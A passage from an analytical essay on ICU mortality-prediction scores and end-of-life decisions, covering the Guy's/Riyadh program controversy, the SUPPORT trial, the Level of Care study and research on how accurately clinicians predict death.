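Coakley and Bihari disagreed mainly about money. Coakley thought that any saving from limiting treatment was incidental and that only the patient's well-being should count. He hoped that Bihari's real aim was humanitarian. Bihari thought that the patients who could not get a bed had a moral claim too.

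A consultant microbiologist at the Guy's and St Thomas's medical school was the most willing to let a computer take part in the decision. In The Independent's *Computerised predictions of mortality*, the microbiologist noted that doctors learn to start treatment rather than stop it, and that even experienced ones make mistakes. The writer argued that people should not be afraid to entrust part of the decision to computers, as they do when they fly, if computers consistently outperformed doctors and strict ethical guidelines were in place, but doubted that a computer could ever determine when spending large sums on one patient becomes unethical.

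The conditions are sensible, but the comparison with flying is imperfect because a false prediction of death goes unnoticed once a doctor has acted on it. Investigators usually find out when an autopilot fails.

### Evidence, rationing and cover

Bihari wanted the program to inform doctors and families, free beds and help him stay within a smaller budget. Each purpose needs its own justification, and his critics were often responding to different purposes.

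A prediction of death from the program was strong evidence that a patient would die. About 16% of all the patients in the Guy's study died, compared with 96% of those the program predicted would die. The risk for patients without such a prediction was only slightly lower than average, at 12%. An experienced doctor would learn less from a prediction than these figures suggest, because the doctor has seen the same blood tests and may already expect the patient to die. Other hospitals also could not assume the same accuracy, since a fifth of the program's predictions of death in Glasgow were false. Even so, a doctor can properly weigh the prediction with everything else and tell the family how often it is wrong, which is the use Coakley thought helpful.

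Rationing requires someone to judge that another patient would gain more from the bed, and the program had no information about the people waiting for one. The Guy's figures still allow a rough calculation. Stopping treatment at every prediction of death would have taken six lives and released enough money for about 370 average admissions. The policy would have saved more lives than it took if intensive care improved the survival chances of the patients being refused admission by an average of more than about 1.6 percentage points. That is not a high threshold, so Bihari's argument about beds is serious. At Glasgow's error rate, the threshold would be four or five times higher.

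The arithmetic leaves out the doctors' duty to the six patients they had already accepted. These patients would have lived if treatment had continued, and nobody had asked them to give up their places. A society might still adopt such a rule, as it might decide how much to spend on intensive care, but it would have to do so openly. A single consultant with a budget to meet lacked the standing to adopt it.

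Bihari's two arguments about resources also conflict. Ten per cent of his budget was £330,000, more than enough to cover a cut of between £99,000 and £231,000. But a unit saves most of that money only if it leaves the bed empty and employs fewer staff. If it gives the bed to a patient it would otherwise have refused, as he proposed in his letter, more people get treatment but the budget problem remains.

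A doctor or manager can use a score as cover by deciding on other grounds and then giving the score as the reason. One way to detect this is to ask whether a different score would have changed the decision. Suppose a unit runs short of money and lowers the program's cut-offs until it has stopped enough treatment to meet its budget. Each family hears that the computer has predicted death, but a year earlier a patient with the same prognosis would have stayed on the ventilator. Calling the treatment futile would make the change even harder to notice.

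By this test, Bihari's broadcast did little to hide the budget's role, because he named the budget himself. His colleagues instead accused him of using the threat of a death computer to fight the cuts. The microbiologist thought Bihari came close to admitting this in his letter, though he did not do so explicitly. The newspaper reported no case in which he had stopped treatment because of the program.

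The trust kept the program for audit, which prevented it from choosing who would die. But if Bihari's estimate was right, doctors were still turning away a quarter of the patients referred to them, using criteria that nobody had published. A Brazilian review, *Ethics in the use of prognostic scores in intensive care units* (2022), cites research from 1999 in which the number of free beds influenced admission decisions more than anything else. A doctor who refuses a patient because the unit is full can hide that reason by citing a poor prognosis, with or without a computer's prediction.

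### When a score relieves a doctor's anxiety

Doctors with nothing to hide may still want a score. In *Sepsis-related organ failure assessment and withholding or withdrawing life support* (1998), Nolla, León and colleagues followed 372 intensive care patients. Of the 56 who died in the unit, 25 died after doctors withheld life support and 9 after doctors withdrew it. The patients whose life support was withdrawn had spent five days at their maximum SOFA score, a daily measure of organ failure, compared with two days for the survivors. The team concluded that daily SOFA scores were useful when doctors were considering either step, especially if treatment was not helping. They acknowledged that relying on scores might cause ethical problems, but said it might also reduce anxiety.

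The study measured scores, lengths of stay and deaths, so the remark about anxiety is a suggestion, not a finding. It is plausible, though, and *Ethics in the use of prognostic scores in intensive care units* offers an explanation. When scarcity prevents doctors from doing what they believe is best for a patient, the moral strain leads them to look for standard, objective solutions. Standard procedures reduce doctors' uncertainty and also their personal accountability when treatment fails. The review concludes that using scores alone and indiscriminately is not ethically acceptable, even in an emergency.

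If a doctor lies awake wondering whether a patient might have recovered, good evidence about the chances of recovery ought to ease the worry, in proportion to how good the evidence is. A doctor who learned from the Guy's study that about one in 23 such patients survived could reasonably feel less doubt, though still some. The relief may even improve decisions. If doctors learn to start treatment but not to stop it, as the microbiologist wrote, anxious doctors will sometimes keep a dying patient on a ventilator for their own sake. Coakley thought the harm done by false hope was immeasurable.

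Relief is much harder to defend when it comes from the feeling that somebody else has decided, because a doctor who stops worrying when the coffin appears also stops thinking about questions the program could not answer. The program could not determine whether a patient would have accepted a one-in-20 chance of survival if it meant another fortnight on a ventilator, or whether the hospital should spend its money elsewhere.

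Doctors can honestly pass on some of the burden only when a hospital or health service has publicly adopted a rule for allocating beds. A doctor who applies the rule can then fairly say that the choice was not a personal one, and patients and relatives know whom to hold to account. At Guy's in 1994 the trust had refused to authorise any clinical use of the program, the ethics committee had not considered it, and Bihari's defence was that computers do not make decisions. If he had used it clinically, he and his staff would still have been wholly responsible, even if the program had made the responsibility feel lighter.

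### The model that kept patients in

Rene Chang, one of the program's inventors, later worked with Kathleen Daly and Richard Beale on a model with a very different purpose, which was to find patients at risk of dying on an ordinary ward after leaving intensive care. Some such patients may have died because the unit needed the bed and moved them too early. *Reduction in mortality after inappropriate early discharge from intensive care unit* (Daly, Beale and Chang, 2001) describes the model. They used data from Guy's and 19 other British units, with 5,475 patients to develop the model and 8,449 to test it. It calculated risk from age, end-stage disease, length of stay, physiology and heart or chest surgery.

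In the test group, the model classed 34% of patients as at risk. A quarter of these died after leaving the unit, compared with 4% of the others. Three out of four at-risk patients survived, so the model would be very poor at predicting death. But a patient wrongly classed as at risk would only spend two unnecessary days in intensive care. The same hospital could use a far less accurate model because its mistakes were much less harmful.

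Two more days for a third of all patients leaving a unit would have required a great deal of intensive care in a country already short of it, leaving fewer beds for people waiting. Daly and colleagues estimated that the longer stay could cut deaths among at-risk patients by 39%, preventing about one death for every ten patients kept in, or for every 20 extra days of care. On that estimate, the longer stay would have been an excellent use of beds.

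The evidence for the estimate is weaker than it looks. An earlier study, *Prolonging ICU stay reduces the number of ward deaths* (Daly, Beale and Chang, 2000), looked back at 562 patients whom the model had classed as at risk in their last days in the unit. The 63 patients last classed as at risk 48 hours before they left had significantly better survival than the 311 who were still at risk on the day they left. But by the model's own measure, the 63 had improved before discharge, so they may have done better because they were already recovering, not because they stayed longer. Daly and colleagues wrote that a prospective study would have to confirm the benefit. Such a study would be far easier to run than a trial of the program's predictions of death, because doctors could act on the model's advice and still find out whether it had been right.

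## Trials that gave doctors survival estimates

Bihari defended the Riyadh program as one more source of information for doctors and families. Researchers can test that claim by giving doctors survival estimates, leaving every decision to the doctors, and measuring what changes. Teams in France, Britain and the United States had done so by 1995.

### Early results from France and Britain

William Knaus, who had led the development of APACHE, and French colleagues studied patients with several failing organs in *Do Objective Estimates of Chances for Survival Influence Decisions to Withhold or Withdraw Treatment?* (Knaus, Rauss and colleagues, 1990). They first recorded how these patients fared and how often their doctors limited or stopped treatment. They used these records to calculate survival estimates, which doctors in 25 intensive care units were to receive daily during a second period.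 Eight units did not take part. In the other 17, there was a small but statistically significant change in decisions to limit or stop treatment between the two periods.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the estimates from the effects of other changes between the two periods. French doctors' attitudes to stopping treatment may have been shifting anyway. The later patients may have been sicker or less sick than the earlier ones, or one or two units may have had a new director with firm views. Doctors who knew that researchers were studying these decisions may have made or recorded them differently. The 17 units that took part may also have differed from the eight that did not, for instance by being more open to such estimates.

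A significance test can't exclude any of this, because it measures only how often chance alone would produce such a difference. The researchers would have needed a second set of units, chosen at random, that worked without the estimates over the same months, so that any national trend would have affected both sets.

In a British study published in *The Lancet* in 1993, Murray and colleagues examined computer-based predictions for patients with head injuries. When doctors had the predictions, they used certain treatments more often in patients predicted to do well and less often in those predicted to do poorly.

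A general trend is less likely to explain a change in both directions, because doctors who were simply growing readier to limit treatment would probably have treated both groups less. The British result is therefore better evidence than the French one that predictions can influence care. It also shows that they can do so without anyone deciding to withdraw life support, since doctors can do a little more for one patient and a little less for another. This may or may not have been good for the patients. Concentrating effort on people who can benefit makes sense if the predictions are right, but a patient who gets less treatment because of a low survival estimate is also less likely to survive and show that the estimate was wrong.

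### How SUPPORT worked

The largest test was the American Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments (SUPPORT). It cost $29 million, according to GeriPal's *Legacy of SUPPORT 15 Years Later* (2010). Five teaching hospitals enrolled 9,105 adults who each had at least one of nine life-threatening diagnoses, such as metastatic lung cancer or sepsis with organ failure. Many spent time in intensive care, but the study did not require it. Within six months, 47% had died.

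*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reported a study with two phases. In the first, researchers followed 4,301 patients for two years without intervening and found shortcomings in their care. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients preferred to avoid resuscitation. Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death. Of the patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care.

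The second phase was a controlled trial with 4,804 patients. The researchers randomised groups of doctors, sorted by specialty, which placed 2,652 patients in the intervention group and 2,152 in the control group. If they had randomised individual patients, the same doctor would have received reports on only some patients and might have applied the lessons to the rest.

This choice weakened the evidence, because a few groups of doctors provide much less independent evidence than thousands of separately randomised patients. *Communication and decision making in seriously ill patients*, a review of SUPPORT's findings, lists the doctor's specialty among the strong determinants of whether a patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. The control group could by chance have included more of the specialties that wrote such orders readily. The researchers adjusted their results for differences between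 the groups, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Even so, the control group gave SUPPORT a great advantage over the French design. SUPPORT's first phase began in 1989, and the trial ran from 1992 to 1994. The preface to *Improving End of Life Care* (Asch, Burt and colleagues, 2005) recounts that in the meantime the US Supreme Court affirmed a right to refuse life-sustaining treatment, and a new federal law, the Patient Self-Determination Act, encouraged people to state their wishes in advance. Comparing only the two phases would have mixed the effects of these events with those of the intervention.

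Doctors in the intervention group received a report on each patient that contained forecasts but no recommendations. The forecasts covered the chance of surviving to each day over the next six months, the likely outcome of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, and the chance of severe disability at two months.

A specially trained nurse also worked with each patient, and talked with the family, the doctor and the hospital staff. The nurse found out what the patient wanted, explained the likely outcomes, drew attention to pain, and helped people plan ahead. The trial tested the reports and the nurse together, so if care had improved, it could not have shown which of the two caused the improvement.

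### Five outcomes, none improved

The researchers had named five outcomes they hoped to improve. The table gives the adjusted ratio for each, comparing the intervention group with the control group. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Adjusted ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence or timing of do-not-resuscitate orders | 1.02 | 0.90 to 1.15 |
| Doctors' knowledge that a patient did not want resuscitation | 1.22 | 0.99 to 1.49 |
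| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.07 |
| Level of reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00 to 1.33 |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.12 |

The share of patients who discussed their wishes about resuscitation with a doctor also hardly differed, at 37% in the control group and 40% in the intervention group.

The interval for days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma makes a reduction of more than about 13% unlikely, and the interval for hospital resources makes even a 2% saving unlikely. The trial came closest to success in improving doctors' knowledge of their patients' wishes, where the data are compatible with either no effect or a useful improvement. Reported pain was, if anything, worse in the intervention group.

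In *The Best Laid Plans*, Moskowitz and Nelson (1995) introduced a collection of responses to the trial. They asked whether the intervention had been faulty, doctors were too set in their ways, or reformers had misunderstood the problem from the start.

### Did the reports arrive, and did anyone listen?

Other researchers soon offered many explanations for SUPPORT's failure. In *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000) sorted the published explanations into 11 categories and examined ten. They concluded that none of the ten could account for the failure, although some raised important concerns. Several of the reviewers had helped to run SUPPORT, so they were partly judging their own work. They also considered the explanations one at a time, but several could together account for a failure that none explains alone.

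Poor delivery probably doesn't explain the SUPPORT trial's result, because doctors could have read the forecast for most patients. Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000), in *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, found that 83% of the prognostic reports reached the team caring for the patient on time on the third day.

The patients' own wishes reached the team much less reliably. In the first week, the researchers had no statement of preferences from 56% of patients, many of whom were presumably too ill to give one. For the other 44%, the team received the information on time in only 39% of cases, so only about 17% of all patients had their own views delivered on time. Interviews with surrogates, the relatives or others who decide for patients unable to do so, partly filled the gap, and 72% of those reports arrived on time in the first week.

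Murphy and colleagues concluded that SUPPORT's staff had carried out the intervention "vigorously and completely". That is a fair description of how they delivered forecasts to doctors, but it overstates how fully they conveyed patients' preferences. Doctors often learned a patient's chance of surviving two months without learning whether the patient would accept another month on a ventilator to survive that long.

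Some critics argued that doctors had found it too easy to ignore the nurses, or that the intervention had been too polite. The nurses averaged 8.5 contacts with each patient and 11.7 with other staff, but only 3.5 with doctors, who wrote the orders. Still, they felt fully involved in 81% of cases and had at least a limited role in another 14%. A doctor who spoke to a nurse about a patient three or four times received at least part of the intervention. It is harder to establish whether the doctor read the report carefully, because the records only cover delivery.

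Another complaint was that the help came too late in each patient's illness. This complaint has some merit for the very sickest, who often died within days of the third-day forecast. It has much less merit for the 1,494 SUPPORT patients who spent at least 14 days in intensive care. *Decision-Making and Outcomes of Prolonged ICU Stays in Seriously Ill Patients* (2000) reports that their median time there was 35 days, so a forecast on the third day left weeks to discuss it. Fewer than 40% of these patients or their surrogates said a doctor had talked to them about the prognosis or their wishes. These figures come from both phases of SUPPORT, so they include patients whose doctors received no reports.

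### How much the forecast added

Doctors had little reason to change their plans after reading the report if they already knew what it would contain. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) describes how SUPPORT made its forecasts and compares them with doctors' own. The model used the patient's diagnosis, age, days in hospital before entering the study, neurological function, any cancer, and 11 physiological measurements from the third day. Its AUC for survival to six months was 0.79 in the first phase and 0.78 among 4,028 patients in the second. Doctors ranked the second group by likelihood of survival as well as the model did, but the model's probabilities were slightly better calibrated.

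Zhong and Lynn's 1999 paper, *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, compared doctors' survival estimates more closely with the model's, using 1,757 SUPPORT patients with advanced cancer. The doctors' average estimate, the model's average estimate and the actual survival rate were almost identical at both two and six months. For individual patients, the doctors' estimates sometimes differed substantially from the model's, and in those cases the doctors were about as likely to be more optimistic as more pessimistic.

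So an average doctor with an average patient learned little from the report. But the disagreements over individual patients were informative. Knaus, Harrell and colleagues found that combining the doctors' forecasts with the model's raised the AUC to 0.82. In every 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the combination would rank about four more pairs correctly than the model alone. It was also better at identifying patients whose chance of survival was very high or very low.

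Each forecast must have included information that the other lacked. The model drew consistently on thousands of outcomes, and the doctor had seen the patient. This supports using a severity score as a second opinion, as Thibault advised, rather than replacing either source with the other. However, the 0.82 came from combining the two forecasts statistically. A doctor reading a report at the bedside has to combine them informally, and may do so less well than a formula or not at all.

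Patients had the most to learn from the survival estimates. Zhong and Lynn write that those with cancer generally overestimated their chances. Patients who accepted that they had at least a 10% chance of dying within six months were much more likely to prefer comfort care to life extension. Yet the report went to doctors, who already had a good idea of the prognosis, and patients heard about it only if a doctor or nurse raised the subject.

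*Dying patients may not want to discuss treatment* describes interviews with 1,832 patients from the trial years. Fewer than a quarter had discussed resuscitation with their doctors, and 58% of the rest did not want to. Many of those reluctant patients also told researchers that they did not want life-extending treatment. Without a conversation, a hospital would probably have given it to them.

### Forecasts that seldom called for a decision

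The report would rarely have given doctors a reason to stop treatment, even if they trusted it completely. Lynn, Harrell and colleagues (1997), in *Prognoses of Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients on the Days Before Death*, looked back at the estimates for SUPPORT patients who had died. On the day before death, the median estimated chance of surviving two more months was 17%, and a quarter of the patients had estimates above 40%. A week before death, the median was 51%.

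The median estimated chance of survival on the last day varied greatly by disease. It was 11% for patients in a coma, 17% for those with lung cancer and 62% for those with congestive heart failure. Doctors' own estimates were similar. For more than half of these patients, a doctor waiting for the chance to fall below 10% would still have been waiting on the day before they died.

These figures don't mean that the forecasts were bad, because some patients with a 17% chance survive, and a study that looks back only from deaths leaves them out. Among patients with long stays in intensive care, the average predicted chance of surviving six months was 46% on the third day, and 45% were alive at six months, so the forecast was almost exactly right for the group. But the average was still 47% on the fourteenth day, and only a fifth of these patients ever had an estimate below 10%.

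A 46% chance of living another six months is a good reason to ask what the patient would want if things went badly, but not a reason to turn off a ventilator. Doctors don't need a precise survival estimate to ask about the patient's wishes.

Some critics argued that SUPPORT had treated do-not-resuscitate orders as a simple yes or no, or had measured the wrong outcomes. After a poor forecast, for instance, a doctor might have decided not to start dialysis but left the resuscitation order unchanged. But if doctors had often stopped ventilators earlier, or kept dying patients out of intensive care, the number of days patients spent there before death should have fallen. SUPPORT counted those days and found almost no difference. The trial could therefore have missed small changes in treatment, but probably not a widespread move away from life support.

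### Habit and the supply of beds

Lynn, DeVries and colleagues' eleventh explanation was that trying to improve care one decision at a time was a mistake. They left it for a companion paper, *Rethinking Fundamental Assumptions*, in which Lynn, Arkes and colleagues (2000) suggested that routine practice and social expectations shape a patient's course more than anyone's deliberate choice. They thought reformers would achieve more by changing how hospitals work and what insurers pay for.

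The trial's failure can't by itself establish this, because an ineffective report would have produced the same result, but there is some separate evidence. The doctor's specialty, the patient's age and the hospital's location all strongly influenced whether a patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. Zhong and Lynn also report that where patients died was strikingly correlated with the local availability of hospital beds. If so, two patients with the same prognosis and wishes could die in different places because one lived in a region with more beds.

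Habit explains why doctors might read an accurate forecast, agree with it and carry on as before. But it can't be the only reason, since the British doctors did adjust their treatment of head injuries when they had predictions, possibly because those predictions bore directly on a few specific treatments for one kind of injury. A SUPPORT report covered six months of a serious illness, and doctors had to work out which orders, if any, to change.

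In an essay for the 2005 collection, Joanne Lynn concluded that most patients should receive roughly the right care even if nobody makes a strong choice, much as maternity wards came to offer routinely what mothers once had to request. Some later researchers moved in that direction by adding steps to doctors' routine. *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (2025) reports a trial of electronic prompts that ran from 2018 to 2020.

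### A rule to stop at a 1% chance

SUPPORT's researchers also estimated what would happen if doctors had to follow the forecast. In *Prognosis-based Futility Guidelines* (1994), Teno, Murphy and colleagues used the 4,301 patients from the first phase to simulate a public policy that would forbid life-sustaining treatment for anyone whose estimated chance of surviving two months was 1% or less on the third day of the study.

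The rule would have covered 115 of the 4,301 patients (2.7%). All but one died within six months, and almost 86% died within five days of the forecast. If the one who lived longer counts as a false prediction of death, 0.9% of the predicted deaths were wrong. With so few predictions, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%. SUPPORT had also built its model from these same patients, so the forecasts might be less accurate for others.

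Stopping treatment on the third day would have avoided 199 of the 1,688 days that the 115 patients spent in hospital, and $1.2 million of their $8.8 million in charges. Averaged over all 4,301 patients, 199 days is about an hour each. At Guy's, by contrast, patients predicted to die spent 62% of their intensive care days there after the prediction.

The savings were small partly because patients died quickly and partly because doctors had often limited treatment already. Of the 115 patients, 61 had a do-not-resuscitate order before their survival estimate fell to 1%, and another 18 got one within five days. Staff did not try to resuscitate 80% of the patients who died, and doctors had withdrawn a ventilator from 30%.

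A compulsory rule changes only the cases in which doctors would otherwise have decided differently, and here there were very few. Nearly three-quarters of the days saved would have come from 12 patients, at roughly 12 days each, while the other 103 would have lost about half a day each on average. Six of the 12 were under 51, and one lived for ten months. Most of the money saved would therefore have come from overruling doctors and families who had chosen to continue treatment, often for a younger patient, and who had some reason to do so in at least one case.

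A looser threshold would save more, but it would also stop treatment for more patients who might have survived. With the threshold at a 10% chance of survival, up to one in ten of the patients whose treatment the rule stopped could have survived with continued treatment, even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

### Why a null result does not measure deference

SUPPORT offers some reassurance about a risk Chang and colleagues had acknowledged, that doctors might follow a computer blindly. In these five hospitals, accurate forecasts with no recommendation attached had no detectable effect on the average patient's care. If doctors were strongly inclined to follow a computer, thousands of printed forecasts should have changed their orders measurably.

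SUPPORT's results do not establish, though, that its doctors exercised independent judgment. One doctor might consider a forecast and decide against it, another might leave the report unread, and a third might find that it matched what they already thought. Only the first has overridden the forecast, but all three would write the same orders and contribute identically to the trial's ratios.

Deference is just as hard to detect. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 70% chance of surviving two months, sees the model's estimate of 45%, and adopts it without further thought. The doctor has deferred completely on the prognosis but may still continue every treatment, because a 45% chance is well worth pursuing. An unchanged treatment plan therefore doesn't show that the doctor's opinion stayed the same. The Riyadh program's predictions of death would have been easier to act on, since a doctor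 who accepted one had a fairly obvious next step.

To observe deference, researchers would have to record the doctor's own estimate, show the doctor the model's estimate, record the doctor's estimate again and then track the decision. *Prognostic Estimates Among ICU Clinicians* (2024), a trial registration, describes a plan to study part of this sequence by testing whether giving doctors and nurses a score helps them predict one-year mortality more accurately for patients who have spent 14 days on a ventilator.

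Relias Media's *Unexpected Findings on Web-Based Tool for ICU Surrogates* describes a trial with families, in which researchers tested a decision aid with 416 surrogates of patients who had been on life support for at least ten days. Afterwards, surrogates who had used the aid gave much the same estimates of one-year prognosis as those who had not, so it could hardly have changed their decisions by changing their estimates. Doctors' estimates do seem to be related to their actions, since *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* links doctors' own estimates of a survival chance below 10% with later limits on life support.

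SUPPORT's averages could also hide opposite effects. The reports might have led doctors who were more optimistic than the model to stop treatment earlier, and those who were more pessimistic to continue it. The Riyadh doctors had once used their program's results to justify continuing treatment. Zhong and Lynn found both kinds of disagreement about equally often, so the two effects could have roughly cancelled out. The British study could detect such a pattern because it separated patients with good predictions from those with poor ones.

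This can't explain the whole null result. Doctors who took the forecasts seriously should have talked to patients more often whatever the forecast was, but conversations about resuscitation rose only from 37% to 40%. It could, however, explain some of the missing effect on treatment. Researchers could test this by recording each doctor's estimate before the report arrives, then separately analysing the patients for whom the model's survival estimate was lower than the doctor's and those for whom it was higher.

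## What led doctors to withdraw ventilators in fifteen intensive care units

SUPPORT gave doctors forecasts to see whether treatment changed. The Level of Care study, whose main results appeared in 2003, was observational. Its researchers followed 851 adults in 15 intensive care units at large referral hospitals. Every day they asked doctors and nurses how likely each patient was to survive, and asked the doctors what they thought the patient would want. They also recorded when doctors withdrew ventilators.

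Of these patients, 539 (63%) came off the ventilator successfully and 146 (17%) died while still on it. Doctors withdrew it from the other 166 (20%), expecting them to die, and all but six did. Roughly half of the deaths followed a withdrawal. The proportion seems to have changed little since. In *Withdrawal of Mechanical Ventilation in the Intensive Care Unit*, Fehnel, Cooper and colleagues (2025) also report 50% for Americans who die in intensive care.

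Four factors independently predicted withdrawal.

| Factor | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor believed the patient did not want life support | 4.19 | 2.57 to 6.81 |
| The doctor put the chance of surviving intensive care below 10% | 3.49 | 1.39 to 8.79 |
| The doctor expected severe cognitive impairment | 2.51 | 1.28 to 4.94 |
| The patient needed drugs to support the heart or blood pressure | 1.78 | 1.20 to 2.66 |

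A hazard ratio of 3.49 means that, on any given day, doctors were about three and a half times as likely to withdraw the ventilator from a patient whose chance of survival they put below 10% as from an otherwise similar patient. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the true order of the factors could be different.

Neither age nor measured severity of illness was among the strongest determinants of withdrawal. Severity could still influence the decision through doctors' estimates of survival. A doctor who sees several organs failing lowers that estimate, so the severity score adds little once the analysis includes it. The hazard ratios also come from a subgroup of 300 patients already at high risk of death, among whom severity varied less than in the whole study. Age had some connection with withdrawal, since the patients whose ventilators doctors withdrew were on average 64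 years old, compared with 60 for those who died on the ventilator.

The link between severity and stopping treatment was clearer in France. *Withholding or withdrawal of treatment under French rules* covers 43 units where doctors limited treatment for 777 patients. Doctors were more likely to stop a treatment, rather than not start or not increase one, when patients had acute organ failure and high severity scores.

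The doctor's belief about what the patient wanted had the largest hazard ratio of any factor. Mitchell Levy, one of the study's investigators, comments in *Examining choice to cease mechanical ventilation* (2004) that doctors who guess at a patient's wishes are frequently wrong, and that relatives often do no better.

### Better information or less treatment

*Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* (2004) reports that 304 of the same 851 patients (36%) died in intensive care. For 341 patients (40%), doctors had at least once estimated the chance of surviving intensive care at below 10%. Such an estimate predicted death more strongly than the APACHE II score at admission, the daily organ failure score or the need for drugs to support blood pressure.

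At least 37 of those 341 patients must have left intensive care alive, even if doctors had given a low estimate to every patient who died. If an estimate below 10% counts as a prediction of death, at least 11% of those predictions were wrong, and doctors had wrongly predicted death for at least 7% of all survivors. The real figures were probably higher, because each death that doctors did not foresee means one more survivor among the 341. But some patients would be expected to survive in a group whose chances doctors put at up to 10%.

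Doctors' pessimism may have predicted death so well because they had better information than the scores used, or because it led them to withdraw life support, after which the patient died. Doctors withdrew ventilators, blood pressure drugs and dialysis more often after estimating the chance of survival at below 10%. But a doctor who correctly recognises that a patient is dying will also stop treatment, so this pattern fits either explanation.

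The estimate made the most difference for patients with milder organ failure. Patients with severe organ failure often die whatever doctors do, so if withdrawal was causing deaths, the effect would show most clearly among the less severely ill. But the same pattern would appear if doctors had better information than the organ failure score. A doctor who gives up on a patient with few failing organs probably has a reason that the score does not include, such as severe brain damage.

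The nurses' estimates are better evidence that doctors' estimates affected what happened, though the evidence is modest. Nurses don't decide whether to withdraw a ventilator, and their estimates did not independently predict death. Yet nurses spend more time at the bedside, and in some other studies they have judged patients' chances about as well as doctors. If estimates predicted death only because they reflected information about the patient, the nurses' estimates might have added something to the prediction. The evidence is only modest because two people caring for the same patient tend to agree, and a statistical model may then show an independent effect only for the slightly more accurate estimates.

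Withdrawal can also make a doctor's estimate look more predictive in a harmless way, because hazard ratios depend on when patients die as well as on whether they do. In Britain, the median time from a decision to withdraw all active treatment to death was 2.4 hours. If a patient who would have died next week dies today because doctors stopped the ventilator, the earlier death makes the estimate a stronger predictor, even if doctors' estimates were right about every patient.

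The serious worry is that some of the 160 patients who died after withdrawal might have recovered if treatment had continued. The Level of Care data cannot show how many, because nobody knows what would have happened to them. If their true chance of survival was 5%, about eight would have lived, and if it was 20%, about 32. In Riyadh, where nobody acted on the clinicians' predictions, some patients expected to die survived, so the number in the Level of Care study was probably not zero.

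### How accurate clinicians are

*Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 12 studies that compared predictions made by doctors and by severity scores in the first 24 hours. In the seven studies with suitable data, doctors had a pooled AUC of 0.85 and the scores 0.63. Sinuff and colleagues still considered both only moderately accurate and of limited use for decisions on the first day.

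The comparison probably overstates the doctors' advantage over severity scores, because an AUC of 0.63 is unusually low for such a score. Doctors treating a patient can also influence whether their own prediction comes true, while a score that nobody consults doesn't affect the outcome.

Doctors did less well in five intensive care units in Philadelphia in 2013 and 2014. Between patients' third and sixth days in intensive care, 47 doctors and 128 nurses made yes-or-no predictions for 303 patients and rated their confidence. The doctors' AUC for death in hospital was 0.67, and they predicted only 29 of 69 deaths. The reported accuracy figures imply that about four in ten of the patients they expected to die in hospital were discharged alive.

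The same doctors predicted death within six months better, with an AUC of 0.76, though about 18% of the patients they expected to die in that time survived. For the 41% of patients about whom doctors felt confident, the AUC was 0.90 and about 6% of predicted deaths were false. The 6% figure is based on roughly 35 predictions, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. The investigators were only partly right that six-month outcomes were less open to self-fulfilling predictions than hospital deaths, because more than half of the patients who died within six months had died in hospital.

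Doctors were worst at predicting whether survivors would be able to remember things, think clearly and solve everyday problems. Their AUC was 0.61 and barely higher when they were confident, and nurses' predictions were no better than chance. Yet doctors in the Level of Care study were two and a half times as likely to withdraw a ventilator when they expected severe cognitive impairment. Severe impairment may be easier to foresee than the milder problems counted in the Philadelphia study, but doctors still seem to have given considerable weight to a kind of forecast they make badly.

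Later studies disagree about how well clinicians predict death, partly because they asked for predictions at different times. Cox, Onrust and colleagues (2021), in *The simple observational critical care studies*, asked for predictions within three hours of admission to a unit in Groningen, the Netherlands. The AUC for hospital death was 0.68 for doctors, 0.62 for nurses and 0.61 for students who had examined the patient once. All three groups were too optimistic. Doctors expected 17% of patients to die and students expected 11%, but 22% died. Combining the three predictions gave an AUC of 0.70.

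Bogaert, Depauw and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of ICU nurses versus physicians*, report much higher AUCs for death in intensive care among surgical patients in Ghent, Belgium, at 0.90 for doctors and 0.85 for nurses. With only about 20 deaths among 162 patients, the difference was not significant. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU*, report that doctors in a Shanghai unit correctly predicted whether patients would survive to 28 days in 90% of cases, and nurses in only 64%. A percentage of correct predictions is hard to compare with an AUC, because where few patients die, someone who predicts survival for everybody will usually be right.

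Clinicians' predictions are still useful alongside a score. In Philadelphia, adding doctors' and nurses' predictions to a model based on APACHE III and other clinical data significantly improved its forecasts of death. Combining doctors' predictions with the model had brought a similar improvement in SUPPORT. But few of these results would justify stopping treatment on one person's early estimate. *Accuracy of predictions of survival at admission to the intensive care unit* (2001) concluded that predictions made within days of admission were statistically valid but not reliable enough for irrevocable decisions.

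### The same patient with a different doctor

An average AUC doesn't show how much individual doctors differ. O'Brien, Aberegg and colleagues (2009), in *Results from the national sepsis practice survey*, sent American intensive care specialists descriptions of imaginary men with pneumonia and septic shock. All the men had an APACHE II score of 25, which corresponds to a risk of death of about 53% in the standard equation. For a 50-year-old of normal weight with no other illness, the doctors' median estimate was 37%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 10% to 69%.

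Each additional 10 percentage points of predicted mortality was associated with 29% higher odds of recommending some limit on treatment. For two doctors at opposite ends of the range of estimates, the odds would differ by a factor of about four and a half. However, most doctors recommended no limit, and most of the limits recommended were do-not-resuscitate orders, not withdrawal. Only about 41% of those surveyed replied, and doctors may judge a written case differently from a real patient.

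Some of the differences had little to do with survival. Even with the same predictions of death and disability, doctors had nearly six times the odds of recommending a limit if the man had recently diagnosed lung cancer at an early, potentially curable stage. They may have been judging how much a life with cancer was worth prolonging, or thinking beyond the six months they had to consider. Either way, a more accurate survival estimate would not have removed the difference.

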